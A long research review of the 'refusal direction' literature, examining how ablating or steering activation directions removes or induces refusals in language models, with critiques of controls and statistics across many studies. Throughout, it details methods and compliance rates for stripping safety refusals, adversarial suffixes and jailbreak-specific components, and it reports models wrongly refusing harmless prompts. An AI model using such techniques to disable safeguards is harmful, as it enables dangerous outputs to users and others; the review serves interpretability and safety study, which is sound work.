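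Arditi and colleagues point out that the benchmark covers conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the subjects that models refuse. In their example, when asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the intact Llama 3 8B rejected the premise, while the ablated version suggested reasons for a cover-up. The direction may also help the model to contradict a user, or these questions may trigger something like a mild refusal. Either way, removing the direction affects more than the model's responses to harmful requests.

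The appendices also compare removing the direction with subtracting the whole mean-difference vector at one layer. Both methods left Llama 3 8B with a refusal rate of 1%, but the loss on the model's own answers to harmless instructions rose from 0.195 to 0.213 with removal and to 0.441 with subtraction. Subtraction did more damage on this measure in all 13 models. It shifts every activation by the same amount, including those for harmless requests, whereas removal changes an activation only by its component along the direction. This partly answers the worry that setting a component to zero gives it an unusual value, because zero seems to be fairly close to normal for harmless requests in these models.

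### Missing controls and stated limits

Arditi and colleagues do not report ablating a random direction in the main text or the appendices. Their only random control is in a separate experiment on adversarial suffixes, strings of apparent nonsense that stop a model from refusing when added to the end of a request. In Qwen 1.8B, they compared 128 harmful requests alone, with one such suffix, and with random suffixes of the same length. Activations stayed strongly aligned with the refusal direction after a random suffix, but the adversarial suffix reduced the alignment to about the level of harmless requests. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the direction also shifted their attention from the request to the adversarial suffix.

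This is useful evidence because the refusal signal fell along the same direction when a suffix, rather than an edit to the activations, stopped the refusals. But it comes from one suffix and one small model.

The lack of a random control is less serious than it may seem, because removing an ordinary random direction would almost certainly have done nothing. General damage to the model also wouldn't explain why adding the vector makes it refuse to discuss yoga, or why MMLU scores barely change when the direction is removed. A harder control would have been more useful, such as running the same search on other directions along which activations vary as much as they do along the refusal direction.

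Foo and Lee later ran some controls on the speech model Qwen2.5-Omni. Removing a random direction turned none of the model's refusals into harmful answers, compared with 75% for the fitted direction. They also built eight directions by comparing benign prompts with other benign prompts. Removing these changed the token-based refusal score by 0.47 on average and by 1.89 at most, compared with 7.10 for the fitted direction. The fitted direction clearly has a much larger effect on this measure, though directions unrelated to harm also have some effect.

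Arditi and colleagues call their work an existence proof and say their way of finding the direction is probably not the best. They warn that the result may not hold for untested models, particularly larger or proprietary ones, and later studies have found models in which one direction is not enough. They also say the direction's meaning is unclear. The name "refusal direction" describes what the direction does, but the direction could represent harm or danger, or have no simple meaning.

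### Whether refusal depends on one layer

The 13 chosen directions came from layers between 26% and 78% of the way through the models. The search excluded the last fifth of the layers, where removing a direction might only stop the model from writing "I" or "As". The experiment then removed each direction at every layer, so it couldn't show whether refusal depends on any one layer.

An independent replication on Llama-3.1-8B, posted on an AI safety forum, fitted a mean-difference direction at each of the 32 layers, using 297 harmful and 297 harmless prompts. It found that the direction from layer 12 had the largest effect when removed at a single layer. It then used 100 harmful requests to compare three ways of removing directions at many layers.

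| Directions removed | Compliance by phrase matching | Token-based refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 12's direction, at all 32 layers | 97% | −3.67 |
| Each layer's own direction, at all 32 layers | 97% | −0.98 |
| Each layer's own direction, at every layer except 12 | 98% | −0.96 |

The author concludes that refusal is redundant across layers and that no single layer is necessary. The difference between 97% and 98% is one answer, and the author found that the apparent refusals left under the first two methods were compliant answers that contained a listed word. All three methods therefore stopped essentially every refusal, so the compliance rates cannot distinguish them.

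There is also a simpler explanation than redundancy. Suppose layer 10 adds 2 units along the refusal direction, layer 12 adds 4, and refusal depends on the total at layer 20. If researchers leave the direction in place at layer 12 but remove it at layer 13, they still remove the 4 units from layer 12, because the residual stream has carried them forward. Nothing is left at layer 20, even though layer 12 added most of the signal. This would happen whenever neighbouring layers have similar directions, and they probably do, because each layer only adds to the same stream.

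The replication shows that researchers don't need to intervene at layer 12 to stop refusals. It doesn't show that layer 12 is unimportant for producing them, or that other layers could replace it. It also covered only one model and included no random directions or check on whether the answers were harmful. Measured by token scores, layer 12's direction, applied everywhere, weakened refusal more than the layers' own directions did, so a direction from one layer can evidently work well at many others.

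Foo and Lee removed directions one layer at a time, which is a more informative test of depth. Their models join a speech encoder to a text model that already refuses harmful requests, and Foo and Lee wanted to know which part the refusals depend on. They used 588 pairs of spoken requests, each with a harmful request and a benign one on the same subject. In the main test, they fitted directions on some categories of harm and tested them on 238 pairs from four others. Qwen2.5-Omni's refusal score averaged 6.85 before any removal.

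| Where the direction was removed | Change in refusal score |
|---|---|
| Link between speech encoder and text model | −0.01 |
| Layer 8 | −0.10 |
| Layer 14 | −2.51 |
| Layer 16 | −7.10 |
| Layer 17 | −9.19 |
| Layer 20 | −5.43 |
| Layers 8 to 15 together | −6.01 |

The text model's middle and later layers matter far more than the link. The model uses the sound, since switching off the encoder's output reduced the score by 4.7 in a test on 16 clips. But no direction tested at the link had much effect, and removing a 16-dimensional subspace there produced at most 2% of the effect at layer 16. The other four audio models also had their largest effects inside the text model.

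The refusal direction also seems to come from the text model. Foo and Lee fitted a direction on written versions of the requests, then removed it while the model processed the spoken versions. This had 99% of the effect of removing the direction fitted on speech. On the written requests, removing the speech direction had 73% of the effect of removing the text direction. The recordings were word-for-word readings, so the model may be using something like an internal transcript.

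Removing the directions at layers 8 to 15 together had 85% of the effect of removing the one at layer 16. This could mean that later layers restore a signal when it is missing from only one early layer, a form of self-repair. But removing the direction at layer 15 alone has a large effect, which may account for most of the result. Foo and Lee say they located where the score depends on the direction, which may not be where the model computes its refusal. For example, if a signal were written at layers 10 and 12, removing it at any layer from 12 to 20 would have the full effect.

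### Restoring a single number

Foo and Lee also tested whether they could undo the ablation by restoring one number. For each request, they recorded the component along the layer-16 direction at the last token of the prompt. They then removed the direction at every token and added the recorded amount back at every token. They measured recovery as

(score after restoring − score after ablation) / (normal score − score after ablation)

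Recovery is 0 if restoring the number does nothing and 1 if it undoes the ablation completely. The ablation lowered the average score from 6.85 to −0.25. Average recovery was 0.95, so restoring the number brought the score back to about 6.5. Doing the same with a random direction recovered nothing.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because at the last token the procedure subtracts a component and then adds the same component back, so it is bound to come close to the original activation. The recovery is still informative because every other token received the last token's value instead of its own. The score therefore depends mainly on the component at the last token, where the model is about to begin its answer. The test provides little evidence about whether other directions also matter, because the ablation left them in place.

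### Refusal, harm or tone

Harmful and harmless prompts can differ in several ways, and a mean-difference direction may pick up any of them. Arditi and colleagues examined four base models, which have had no instruction or safety training and don't refuse requests. Activations on harmful prompts were already more aligned with the corresponding chat model's refusal direction than activations on harmless ones. Safety training seems to have used this existing distinction, which suggests that the direction originally represented something other than refusal.

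Removing the direction also seems to leave some information about which requests are objectionable. Arditi and colleagues report two single examples from the ablated Llama 3 8B. When asked which of five requests it should reject, it chose the same three as the intact model, although its reasons were muddled. It could also repeat a standard refusal sentence when asked to, so the ablation hadn't simply blocked those words.

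Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested directly whether models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. They compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the template that follows it. At each position, they located one cluster for harmful requests that the model refused and one for harmless requests that it answered. To separate harmfulness from refusal, they then looked at the model's mistakes, which were harmful requests that it answered and harmless requests that it refused.

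At the end of the request, the model's activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the end of the template, they grouped by whether the model refused. Zhao and colleagues therefore take a harmfulness direction from the end of the request and a refusal direction from the end of the template. In Llama 2 the cosine between them is only about 0.1. A low cosine is weak evidence by itself that the two directions represent different concepts, because a model could represent the same concept along different directions at different tokens.

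Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals cannot distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues instead asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. Their conference slides summarise the results:

| Request | Normal answer | After steering with the harmfulness direction | After adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
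| Baking a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Making a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The harmfulness direction changes the answer as a change in perceived harm would. The results for the refusal direction are harder to interpret. Adding it on the harmful request changed the answer from "Certainly", which meant harmful, to "No", although a model that found the request more harmful should have kept answering "Certainly". The direction seems to promote negative replies whatever the question. This effect could also hide a change in perceived harm on the harmless request, where the answer was already "No". Swapping the two words, so that "No" meant harmful, would help to separate these explanations.

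Still, other results also suggest that the two signals are separate. For some prompts designed to get around refusal, the refusal signal was weak while the harmfulness signal remained strong. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also left the harmfulness signal largely unchanged. Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness signal to detect harmful requests. On persuasive prompts to Qwen2, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. *HARC* (2026) uses the same two token positions in a training method meant to link harmfulness and refusal more closely.

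Tone is the remaining possibility. A study posted on the same kind of forum as the layer replication argues that the refusal direction mostly reflects grammar. Its author studied nine models with 82 million to 8 billion parameters, using the first principal component of the differences between 15 pairs of phrases, such as "I can't" and "Of course", as the refusal direction. The author then wrote 20 sets of four sentences. Each set had a harmful and a neutral instruction, and a harmful and a neutral statement. One set included "Write a tutorial on how to make a bomb", the same instruction with "candle" in place of "bomb", and descriptions of bombs and candles.

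Whether a sentence was an instruction or a statement affected its position along the direction far more than whether it was harmful. Partial η², the share of the variation that a factor explains once the other factors are set aside, averaged 0.64 for grammatical form and 0.08 for harm. In 77% of cases, the neutral version scored higher than the harmful one.

The study gives good reason for caution in interpreting a direction, but it doesn't establish what Arditi and colleagues' direction represents. It used a direction taken from phrases that open an answer, averaged activations over whole sentences, and did not ablate anything. Its comparison of instructions with statements also confounds grammar with the presence of something to refuse, since some statements make no request. The harmful and harmless prompts in the original experiment are both mostly instructions, so grammar probably explains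 little of the difference between them.

Grammar also dominated a direction based on harmful instructions minus neutral ones (0.61 against 0.006). However, if the principal component analysis subtracted the average first, as is usual, it removed the shift shared by all the harmful instructions, which is what a harm direction should capture. A plain average of the differences would have been better.

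Foo and Lee provide stronger evidence that wording matters. Their harmful requests were natural instructions, but their benign ones came from templates. When they refitted the direction using naturally worded benign prompts, the effect of removing it at layer 16 shrank from −7.10 to −1.79. That is slightly smaller than the largest effect, 1.89, among their eight directions with no harm contrast. Up to three quarters of the original effect may therefore reflect differences between the two sets of prompts other than harm. The refitted direction still had far more effect at layer 16 than at layer 8, where the change was −0.03.

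They also tested safe requests that sound dangerous. With two other synthetic voices, removing the direction reduced the refusal score on these requests by about 2.9, compared with 6.8 and 7.6 on unsafe requests. They conclude that the direction is linked to refusal but not specific to harm. This seems the best reading of the evidence for directions taken from the end of the prompt. Harm can activate them, and suspicious wording probably can too.

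### Refusal in reasoning models

In an ordinary chat model, the decision whether to refuse must happen by the time the model writes the first word of its answer. Reasoning models first write out their working in a chain of thought, which can run to many sentences, so the decision could happen at many more points. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied four such models in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* Three learned to reason by imitating a larger model's output (distillation). The fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, was trained with reinforcement learning and explicitly taught to reason about safety rules.

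They generated five chains of thought for each of 2,446 prompts and five answers from each chain, then had a language model score the answers from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance. If the chain influences the decision, answers that share a chain should agree more than answers that share only a prompt. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the average standard deviation of the scores was 0.212 among answers to the same prompt and 0.108 among answers from the same chain. In GPT-OSS-20B, it was 0.045 and 0.003.

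These averages overstate the influence of the chain. Suppose that 24 of a prompt's 25 answers are refusals and one complies by chance. The standard deviation of all 25 scores is 0.196. The standard deviation within a chain is 0.4 for the chain with the compliant answer and 0 for the other four, an average of 0.08. This average is 59% lower than 0.196 even though the chains made no difference, so the fall of about half in the distilled Llama model could be partly an artefact.

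The results for individual prompts are much more convincing. On one prompt, the distilled Llama model complied fully in all ten answers from each of two chains and refused in all ten from each of the other three. GPT-OSS-20B also had prompts on which all the answers from a chain complied or all refused. Chance wouldn't produce this, so the chain decides the outcome for some prompts, though Yamaguchi and colleagues chose these cases because the outcome varied.

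For such prompts in the distilled Llama model, the first sentence of the chain often determined the outcome. The average score over 15 attempts was 0.98 when that sentence treated a request about identity theft as a problem to work out, but the score was 0 when it described someone asking the same question. The same two sentences gave 1.00 and 0.13 in a Qwen model distilled from the same teacher. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became fixed more gradually over the chain.

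A direction can therefore affect refusal by changing the model's chain of thought, as well as by acting on the final answer. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these effects in the same distilled Llama model. They steered it away from refusal on 100 harmful requests that it normally refused.

| Steering | Chain of thought | Harmful compliance rate |
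|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0% |
| While writing the answer | Original, kept fixed | 39% |
| While writing the answer | Removed | 70% |
| While writing the chain and the answer | Written anew | 94% |
| None while writing the answer | Taken from the steered run | 48% |

Steering worked much better when it could also change the chain, and a steered chain alone reversed nearly half of the refusals. This is good evidence that the text of the chain carries part of the refusal decision. Yang and colleagues also infer from the 70% figure that the original chain counteracts steering. That is less certain, because removing the chain may itself cause some compliance, and they don't report a test with the chain removed and no steering.

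Scoring is also harder for these models, because they often refuse without a stock apology. On 50 human-labelled responses, phrase matching recognised only 36% of the refusals. Yang and colleagues instead used a safety classifier, which recognised 84%. That error rate makes the gap between 39% and 48% too small to interpret, though 39% and 94% are still far enough apart.

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested ablation on two directions. They found both by comparing prompts or chains that led to refusal with ones that led to compliance, taking one direction from the end of the prompt and the other from the average over the chain. They removed each direction at every layer and token position. The table gives the share of 487 test prompts that still counted as refused.

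| Model | Intact | End-of-prompt direction removed | Chain-of-thought direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.7% | 10.1% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.8% | 4.1% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 8.5% | 7.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4% | 7.0% | 3.5% |

The drops were large, but the ablation was less reliable on harder cases. On 24 prompts that all four intact models refused, the average compliance score after removing the end-of-prompt direction ranged from 0.29 in the distilled Llama model to 0.82 in the distilled Qwen model. The two directions had low cosine similarity in most layers, so refusal in these models probably involves more than one direction. The researchers chose the layers using some of the test prompts, which may make the results slightly better than they would be on new prompts.

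Ablation reduced general ability more in reasoning models than in ordinary chat models. When Yamaguchi and colleagues removed the chain-of-thought direction, scores on difficult maths, science and reasoning tests typically fell by 5–30% of their original value. They suggest that refusal is harder to separate from general ability in reasoning models. The choice of tests may also explain the difference, because theirs require long chains of thought, in which small errors can build up, while most of the earlier benchmarks need only short answers. Running the same tests on both kinds of model would give a fairer comparison.

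The evidence on GPT-OSS-20B is contradictory. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* found no single direction that removed its refusals without breaking the output. It also tested a direction from the last token of the chain of thought, which turned none of the refusals into coherent answers. Yamaguchi and colleagues also saw some breakdown when they removed the end-of-prompt direction, with 40% of the chains on the 24 hard prompts never finishing, up from 2%. But when they removed their chain-of-thought direction, only 4% failed to finish, and many of the completed answers complied.

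The two studies used different prompts and different rules for what counts as a successful answer, which may explain some of the disagreement. In the second study, GPT-OSS-20B judged its own answers. Its scores were broadly similar to another judge's on 200 responses, but that comparison doesn't rule out mistakes on text from an ablated model. A simple check would be to have people read a sample of the ablated answers from both studies and count how many were coherent and harmful.

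## One direction, several directions or a cone

Since 2025, several studies have argued that refusal involves more than one direction. Their evidence supports three different claims. The first is that a model may represent refusal in several dimensions, so that activations on refused requests differ along several refusal-related directions. The second is that researchers may have to remove several directions before the model stops refusing. The third is that several directions may act independently, so that removing one does not change the others.

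The claim about representation doesn't imply the other two. Suppose a layer's activation is (4, 1) for fraud requests, (4, −1) for weapons requests and (0, 0) for harmless ones. The model refuses if the first entry is above 2, and the second entry only determines whether the refusal mentions the law or people's safety. This model represents refusal in two dimensions, but removing the direction (1, 0) is enough to make it answer every request.

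Even if researchers have to remove several directions to stop a model from refusing, those directions may not be independent. Suppose harmful requests produce the activations (4, 0), and the model refuses if either entry is above 2. If the first entry is removed, a backup component writes 4 into the second, so the model still refuses. Researchers then have to remove both directions, but the two aren't independent, because removing the first activates the second.

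Two directions can also be independent even though removing one is enough to stop refusals. For example, if harmful requests have a value of 2 along each direction and the model refuses when the two values add up to more than 3, removing either direction lowers the sum to 2 and stops the refusals without changing the value along the other direction.

### What safety training changes

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, looked for the directions that safety training adds. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct further training to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusal. At each layer, they then fitted a linear map from the activations before this training to those after it:

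x_after ≈ W x_before + b

The matrix W maps the original model's activations to the trained model's. If training had changed nothing, W would be the identity matrix I, so W − I represents what training changed. The singular value decomposition of W − I gives what is called the safety residual space. Its components are the right singular vectors, the directions in the original activations to which the trained model responds most differently from the original.

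For example, suppose training changes (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, 2x₁ + x₂). W − I then has the rows (0, 0) and (2, 0), and its only nonzero singular value is 2. Training adds a component along (0, 1) to any activation that has a component along (1, 0), so the left singular vector is (0, 1) and the right one, which Pan and colleagues would report, is (1, 0).

Dimension here is the number of components needed to account for a chosen share of the sum of squared singular values. After supervised training, this number was 1 in the first ten layers, peaked around layer 20 and returned to 1 at the end of the network. After preference training, it kept rising through the final layers.

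The largest component, called the dominant direction, predicted refusal well in later layers. Removing the dominant direction at layer 25 eliminated the trained model's refusals. This is evidence that removing one direction can be enough to eliminate refusal even when training has changed several dimensions.

The smaller components seem to have narrower functions. Pan and colleagues traced each to the words that contributed most to it. At layer 14, the second component responded to words such as "fictional" and "hypothetical", and the fifth to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-playing jailbreaks. The sixth responded to "Sure, I'm happy to help" together with "Imagine", a combination typical of an automated jailbreak method called PAIR. Removing the sixth component stopped the model from refusing PAIR prompts but left its refusals of other jailbreaks largely intact.

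This result suggests that the sixth component has a specific function, but Pan and colleagues don't report removing random directions for comparison. The model had also been slower to learn to refuse PAIR prompts than most other jailbreaks, so mild damage to the model might have affected those refusals first. Removing the sixth component raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 6.59 to 7.32 on ordinary instructions, while removing the dominant direction raised it only to 7.04.

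The team also suppressed most of the smaller components while leaving the dominant one in place, and refusals fell. This shifted the activations along the dominant direction, so the directions do not act independently. However, the shift was away from the values for harmless requests, which suggests that the intervention pushed the model into an unusual state instead of making the requests look safe.

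Pan and colleagues try to prove that every direction in the space must help the model meet its training objective, but the proof fails. They argue that removing a useless direction would leave the training score unchanged, which would contradict the assumption that training had converged. However, two models with equal scores can both be optimal, so there is no contradiction. Ablation is therefore needed to test whether a small component matters.

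### Concept cones

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of by averaging activations. They wanted directions that made refusal steadily more likely as more was added, and whose removal made the model answer harmful requests without changing its responses to harmless ones.

Removing the mean-difference direction lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular misconceptions, by an average of 5.6 percentage points across seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, compared with 3.1 points for a single optimised direction. Some of the drop that Arditi and colleagues saw on this benchmark may therefore come from how they computed the direction rather than from a deep link between refusal and truthfulness.

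The team then looked for whole regions of such directions. A concept cone with perpendicular basis vectors b₁, …, bₙ contains every vector of the form

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least 0 and not all of them 0

The λ's can't be negative because reversing a refusal direction would weaken refusal. With two basis vectors at right angles, the cone is a quarter of a plane. Wollschläger and colleagues tested each cone by sampling 256 directions from it and removing them one at a time. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, but the weakest directions became much less effective as the dimension increased.

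Removing any single direction in an ideal cone is enough to stop refusal. Cones therefore support almost the opposite of the claim people often cite them for, that researchers must remove several directions.

A cone can also exist when the model's decision depends on only one number. Take the example above, in which harmful requests are at (2, 2) and the model refuses if the two entries add up to more than 3. Let harmless requests be at (0, 0). Removing the direction (cos θ, sin θ) from a harmful request leaves entries that add up to

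2 − 2 sin 2θ

For any θ between 0° and 90°, the sum is between 0 and 2, so the model answers. Adding any of these directions at strength 4 to a harmless request makes the sum at least 4, so the model refuses. All these directions have both required properties and together form a two-dimensional cone, but the decision depends only on the sum.

This example also suggests why larger cones work less well. If n equal entries contribute to the sum, removing one basis vector eliminates only 1/n of it. In a five-dimensional cone, 80% of the sum would remain, so the model would still refuse unless the original sum was barely above the threshold. Wollschläger and colleagues did find that performance tends to degrade first at the basis vectors, which form the edges of the cone.

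Another of their experiments is harder to explain with a single sum. They sampled several directions from a four-dimensional cone in Gemma 2 2B and counted a request as answered if removing any of them worked. With small samples, the model answered more of the harmful requests this way than when they removed one optimised direction and sampled the same number of responses, but the advantage disappeared with larger samples. If only the sum mattered, the central direction would always do best, so different directions probably affect somewhat different requests.

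### Why perpendicular directions can interact

Two directions can be perpendicular and still belong to the same chain of computation. Suppose the residual stream is (4, 0) after layer 5 for a harmful request. Layer 10 adds half of the first entry to the second, producing (4, 2), and the model refuses if the second entry ends up above 1. Removing either of the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) throughout the model stops the refusal, but there is only one pathway, because the second entry gets its value from the first.

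Wollschläger and colleagues found that refusal directions in real models can interact even when they are perpendicular. They optimised a refusal direction to be perpendicular to the mean-difference direction, then removed each one separately. Removing either direction reduced how strongly activations in later layers aligned with the other.

They therefore define two directions λ and μ as representationally independent if removing one doesn't change the activations' alignment with the other at any of the layers studied:

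cos(x, λ) = cos(x with μ removed, λ)

cos(x, μ) = cos(x with λ removed, μ)

Here x is the activation at a given layer. The direction is also removed at all earlier layers, so the test includes any indirect effects. The pair in the example fails the test because removing (1, 0) changes the second entry from 2 to 0.

The search for independent directions penalised changes in alignment, so the directions it found are only approximately independent. It found several in each model. Each additional direction tended to stop fewer refusals, but still far more than random vectors did. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together steadily increased harmful compliance, and removing four or more increased it further than removing the mean-difference direction. Removing several mean-difference directions from different layers produced no similar increase.

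This is the strongest evidence that several directions affect refusal independently, but those directions may share a cause. Suppose an early layer detects harm, and two later components each copy that signal into a different direction. Removing one copy leaves the other unchanged, so the pair passes the test even though both depend on the same detector. *Refusal Is Complicated As Hell*, a forum post about two perpendicular directions linked to different categories of harm, acknowledges that it can't yet prove that geometrically distinct components have different causes.

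Optimisation might also find directions that can change the output but that the model doesn't normally use. To check this, Wollschläger and colleagues searched for text suffixes that would weaken one of the independent directions. The suffixes they found did so and made the model comply 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction did. Ordinary text input can therefore affect this direction. But they also optimised the suffixes directly for compliant answers, so the compliance may have had other causes. They optimised all their refusal directions for the same target answers too, which they say may limit how distinct the directions are.

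### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that aren't harmful. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a mean-difference direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. Some concerned safety, crime or hate speech. Others concerned questions with missing information, tasks the model can't perform, and questions that treat it as human. One set contained harmless prompts that models tend to refuse by mistake.

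In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions for different kinds of refusal had a cosine between 0.4 and 0.6. Directions computed from different samples of the same kind of refusal had an average cosine of at least 0.95, so random variation between samples doesn't explain the differences between kinds. Subject matter might explain them, since samples of the same kind also share subjects.

A cosine of 0.5 between two refusal directions isn't necessarily evidence of a shared refusal component, because most of the directions were computed using the same pool of harmless prompts for comparison. Suppose two kinds of refused request have average activations of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the harmless prompts average (0, 0, 1). These averages are orthogonal to one another. Subtracting the harmless average from the other two gives (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1), which have a cosine of exactly 0.5 only because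 the same vector was subtracted from both.

Joad and colleagues then steered three models towards refusal with each direction. At the strengths used in the main comparison, most directions made the models refuse nearly everything, so their similar effects aren't surprising. Results for Gemma at lower strengths are more informative. The table compares directions at strengths that produced similar refusal rates on harmless prompts.

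| Direction | Steering strength | Prompts it should refuse: refusal rate | Harmless prompts: refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crime | 30 | 98% | 66% |
| Hate speech | 30 | 98% | 65% |
| Mistaken refusals | 30 | 95% | 65% |
| Treating the model as human | 60 | 100% | 66% |
| Tasks it can't perform | 60 | 95% | 69% |
| Questions with no definite answer | 60 | 98% | 71% |

Some directions needed twice the strength, but at that strength they gave nearly the same trade-off between correct and mistaken refusals. One exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen-7B, which left the refusal rate at 50% on prompts the model should refuse and lowered it only from 50% to 47% on harmless ones.

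The directions had a larger effect on how the models refused. In a test on 25 harmful prompts, with the direction for questions that treat the model as human, all of Gemma's refusals cited its own limitations. With most of the safety directions, the refusals mainly cited harm or ethics. The difference was less clear in Llama and Qwen. A score that only counts refusals would not show this variation, which may be one reason refusal looks one-dimensional.

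Removing directions gave less uniform results. After Joad and colleagues removed a safety direction, most safety refusals disappeared, but the models still refused about 30–50% of requests that were incomplete, impossible or unsuitable for other reasons unrelated to safety.

A direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds had a broader effect. On a shared set of prompts that each model had refused, removing this direction stopped 69.5% of refusals in Llama, 81.1% in Gemma and 87.1% in Qwen. Removing the safety direction stopped only 14.1%, 1.8% and 12.5%, respectively. Joad and colleagues interpret the mixed direction's effect as evidence of a large shared component.

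These low figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that removing the safety direction ends safety refusals, since about 65% of the prompts in the shared set concern safety or content policy. The mixed direction was also computed with a different set of harmless prompts, which may account for part of its advantage. Recomputing all the directions with the same harmless prompts would show how much of the gain comes from mixing different kinds of refusal.

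Joad and colleagues also looked for shared features using sparse autoencoders. In each of three layers of Gemma, they listed the 1,000 features most associated with each kind of refusal, and between 878 and 893 features appeared on all 11 lists. This overlap may be misleading, because few features are active at any one token. Many could therefore tie with a score of zero, and the same tied features could fill much of every list. The steering evidence is more convincing. A direction built from only ten features per kind of refusal produced a similar trade-off, while randomly chosen features had much weaker effects.

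### How many directions researchers must remove

Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, tested directly whether removing more directions stops more refusals. The study covers four sizes of Qwen3 (a family of reasoning models) and one older Qwen model. The table shows harmful compliance rates, as judged by language models, after removing directions found with Winninger's method.

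| Model | Intact | One direction removed | Three removed | Five removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% | 77% | 75% | 96% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen3 4B | 2% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0% | 6% | 17% | 19% |

Winninger concludes that at least three directions must be removed from Qwen3 8B for compliance to pass 50%. The experiment tested one, three and five directions, so two might have been enough. The number also depends on how researchers choose the directions. With two other methods, compliance in the same model was only 34% and 37% after five directions were removed.

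As a control, Winninger removed random directions. Compliance in the 1.7B model rose from 0.22 to 0.45, while refusal in the 8B and 14B models did not change even with ten directions removed. The rise in the smallest model is surprising, because a few random directions usually contain very little of an activation. That model already complied with about a fifth of harmful requests, so many of its refusals may have been fragile. Some of the increase in its compliance after removing fitted directions may therefore be due to general disruption. For the larger models, the control shows that removing ten arbitrary directions is not enough to stop refusals, though the random directions probably removed much less of the activation than the fitted ones did.

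The additional directions also did little by themselves. When Winninger left the first direction in place, removing the later ones stopped far fewer refusals. Adding the second direction to harmless requests in the 8B model caused some refusals but soon made the output incoherent. The third and fourth had no clear effect, and the fifth caused no refusals. The later directions may contribute to refusal only when combined with the first, or removing them may weaken something else that refusals need.

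Yamaguchi and colleagues had earlier stopped most of Qwen3-8B's refusals by removing a single direction taken from the end of the prompt, but in Winninger's test, removing the mean-difference direction produced only 7% harmful compliance. The two studies used different prompts and computed their directions from different comparisons. Winninger also required an answer to contain harmful information, while Yamaguchi and colleagues counted refusals. The count of three directions therefore applies to one method and test, and is probably not a fixed property of the model.

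The 14B result is even less certain. Refusal in this model may involve more than five directions, or the method may have failed to find the right ones. The ablation also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and Winninger couldn't explain the drop.

### Stable rank and the wording of refusals

Counting directions requires a cut-off, but stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of them, gives a continuous measure of how concentrated a matrix is. For singular values of (10, 1, 1), the stable rank is

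(100 + 1 + 1)/100 = 1.02

For (5, 5, 5), it is

(25 + 25 + 25)/25 = 3

Both matrices have three nonzero singular values, but one direction accounts for nearly all of the first matrix, while the second is spread equally over three directions.

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* argues that the low stable rank of refusal activations comes partly from repetitive training data. Many example refusals begin with the same word, such as the "I" of "I'm sorry". To represent these openings as a matrix, give each refusal a row and each possible first token a column, with a 1 in the column for the token it uses and zeros elsewhere. The columns are perpendicular, so the squared singular values are simply the number of refusals that begin with each token. The stable rank is therefore

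(number of refusals)/(number with the most common opening)

If all 80 refusals in a dataset begin with "I", the number of distinct openings is 80/80 = 1. With 16 openings used five times each, it is 80/5 = 16. The first-token training loss pushes activations towards the tokens that begin the refusals, so repeated openings should push many examples in a similar direction. This link is only approximate because the push also depends on what the model already predicts and on how each layer transforms the signal.

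The study tested this idea in OLMo 2 1B. Without training the model further, it first selected sets of 80 harmful prompts whose refusals in the dataset used between 1 and 16 different openings. In sets with more varied openings, the activation differences had a higher stable rank, and removing the mean-difference direction increased harmful answers by less. This evidence is only suggestive, because the sets may also have differed in subject.

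Fine-tuning provides a better test. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* trained separate copies of the model to refuse the same 40 harmless chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings. It compared the copies when each first refused at least 60% of the questions. More varied openings produced a higher stable rank, and removing the mean-difference direction then reduced refusals less.

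These results are good evidence that wording can affect how well single-direction ablation works. But they come from one small model with prior safety training, and the study didn't test removing several directions. More varied wording might only spread the same vulnerability across more dimensions. According to the study, varied wording is unlikely to be a complete defence.

### Whether wider models are easier to steer

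Model width, the number of dimensions in the residual stream, could affect all of these results. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev, 2025) argues that wider models represent abstract concepts more linearly, which makes their safety training easier to undo by steering. In its tests, linear probes distinguished positive from negative emotions more accurately in models with more than about 2,000 dimensions.

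The probe result concerns emotion because some of the smaller models had no safety-trained version. The models also came from different families, and wider models usually have more layers and parameters, so width may not be the cause.

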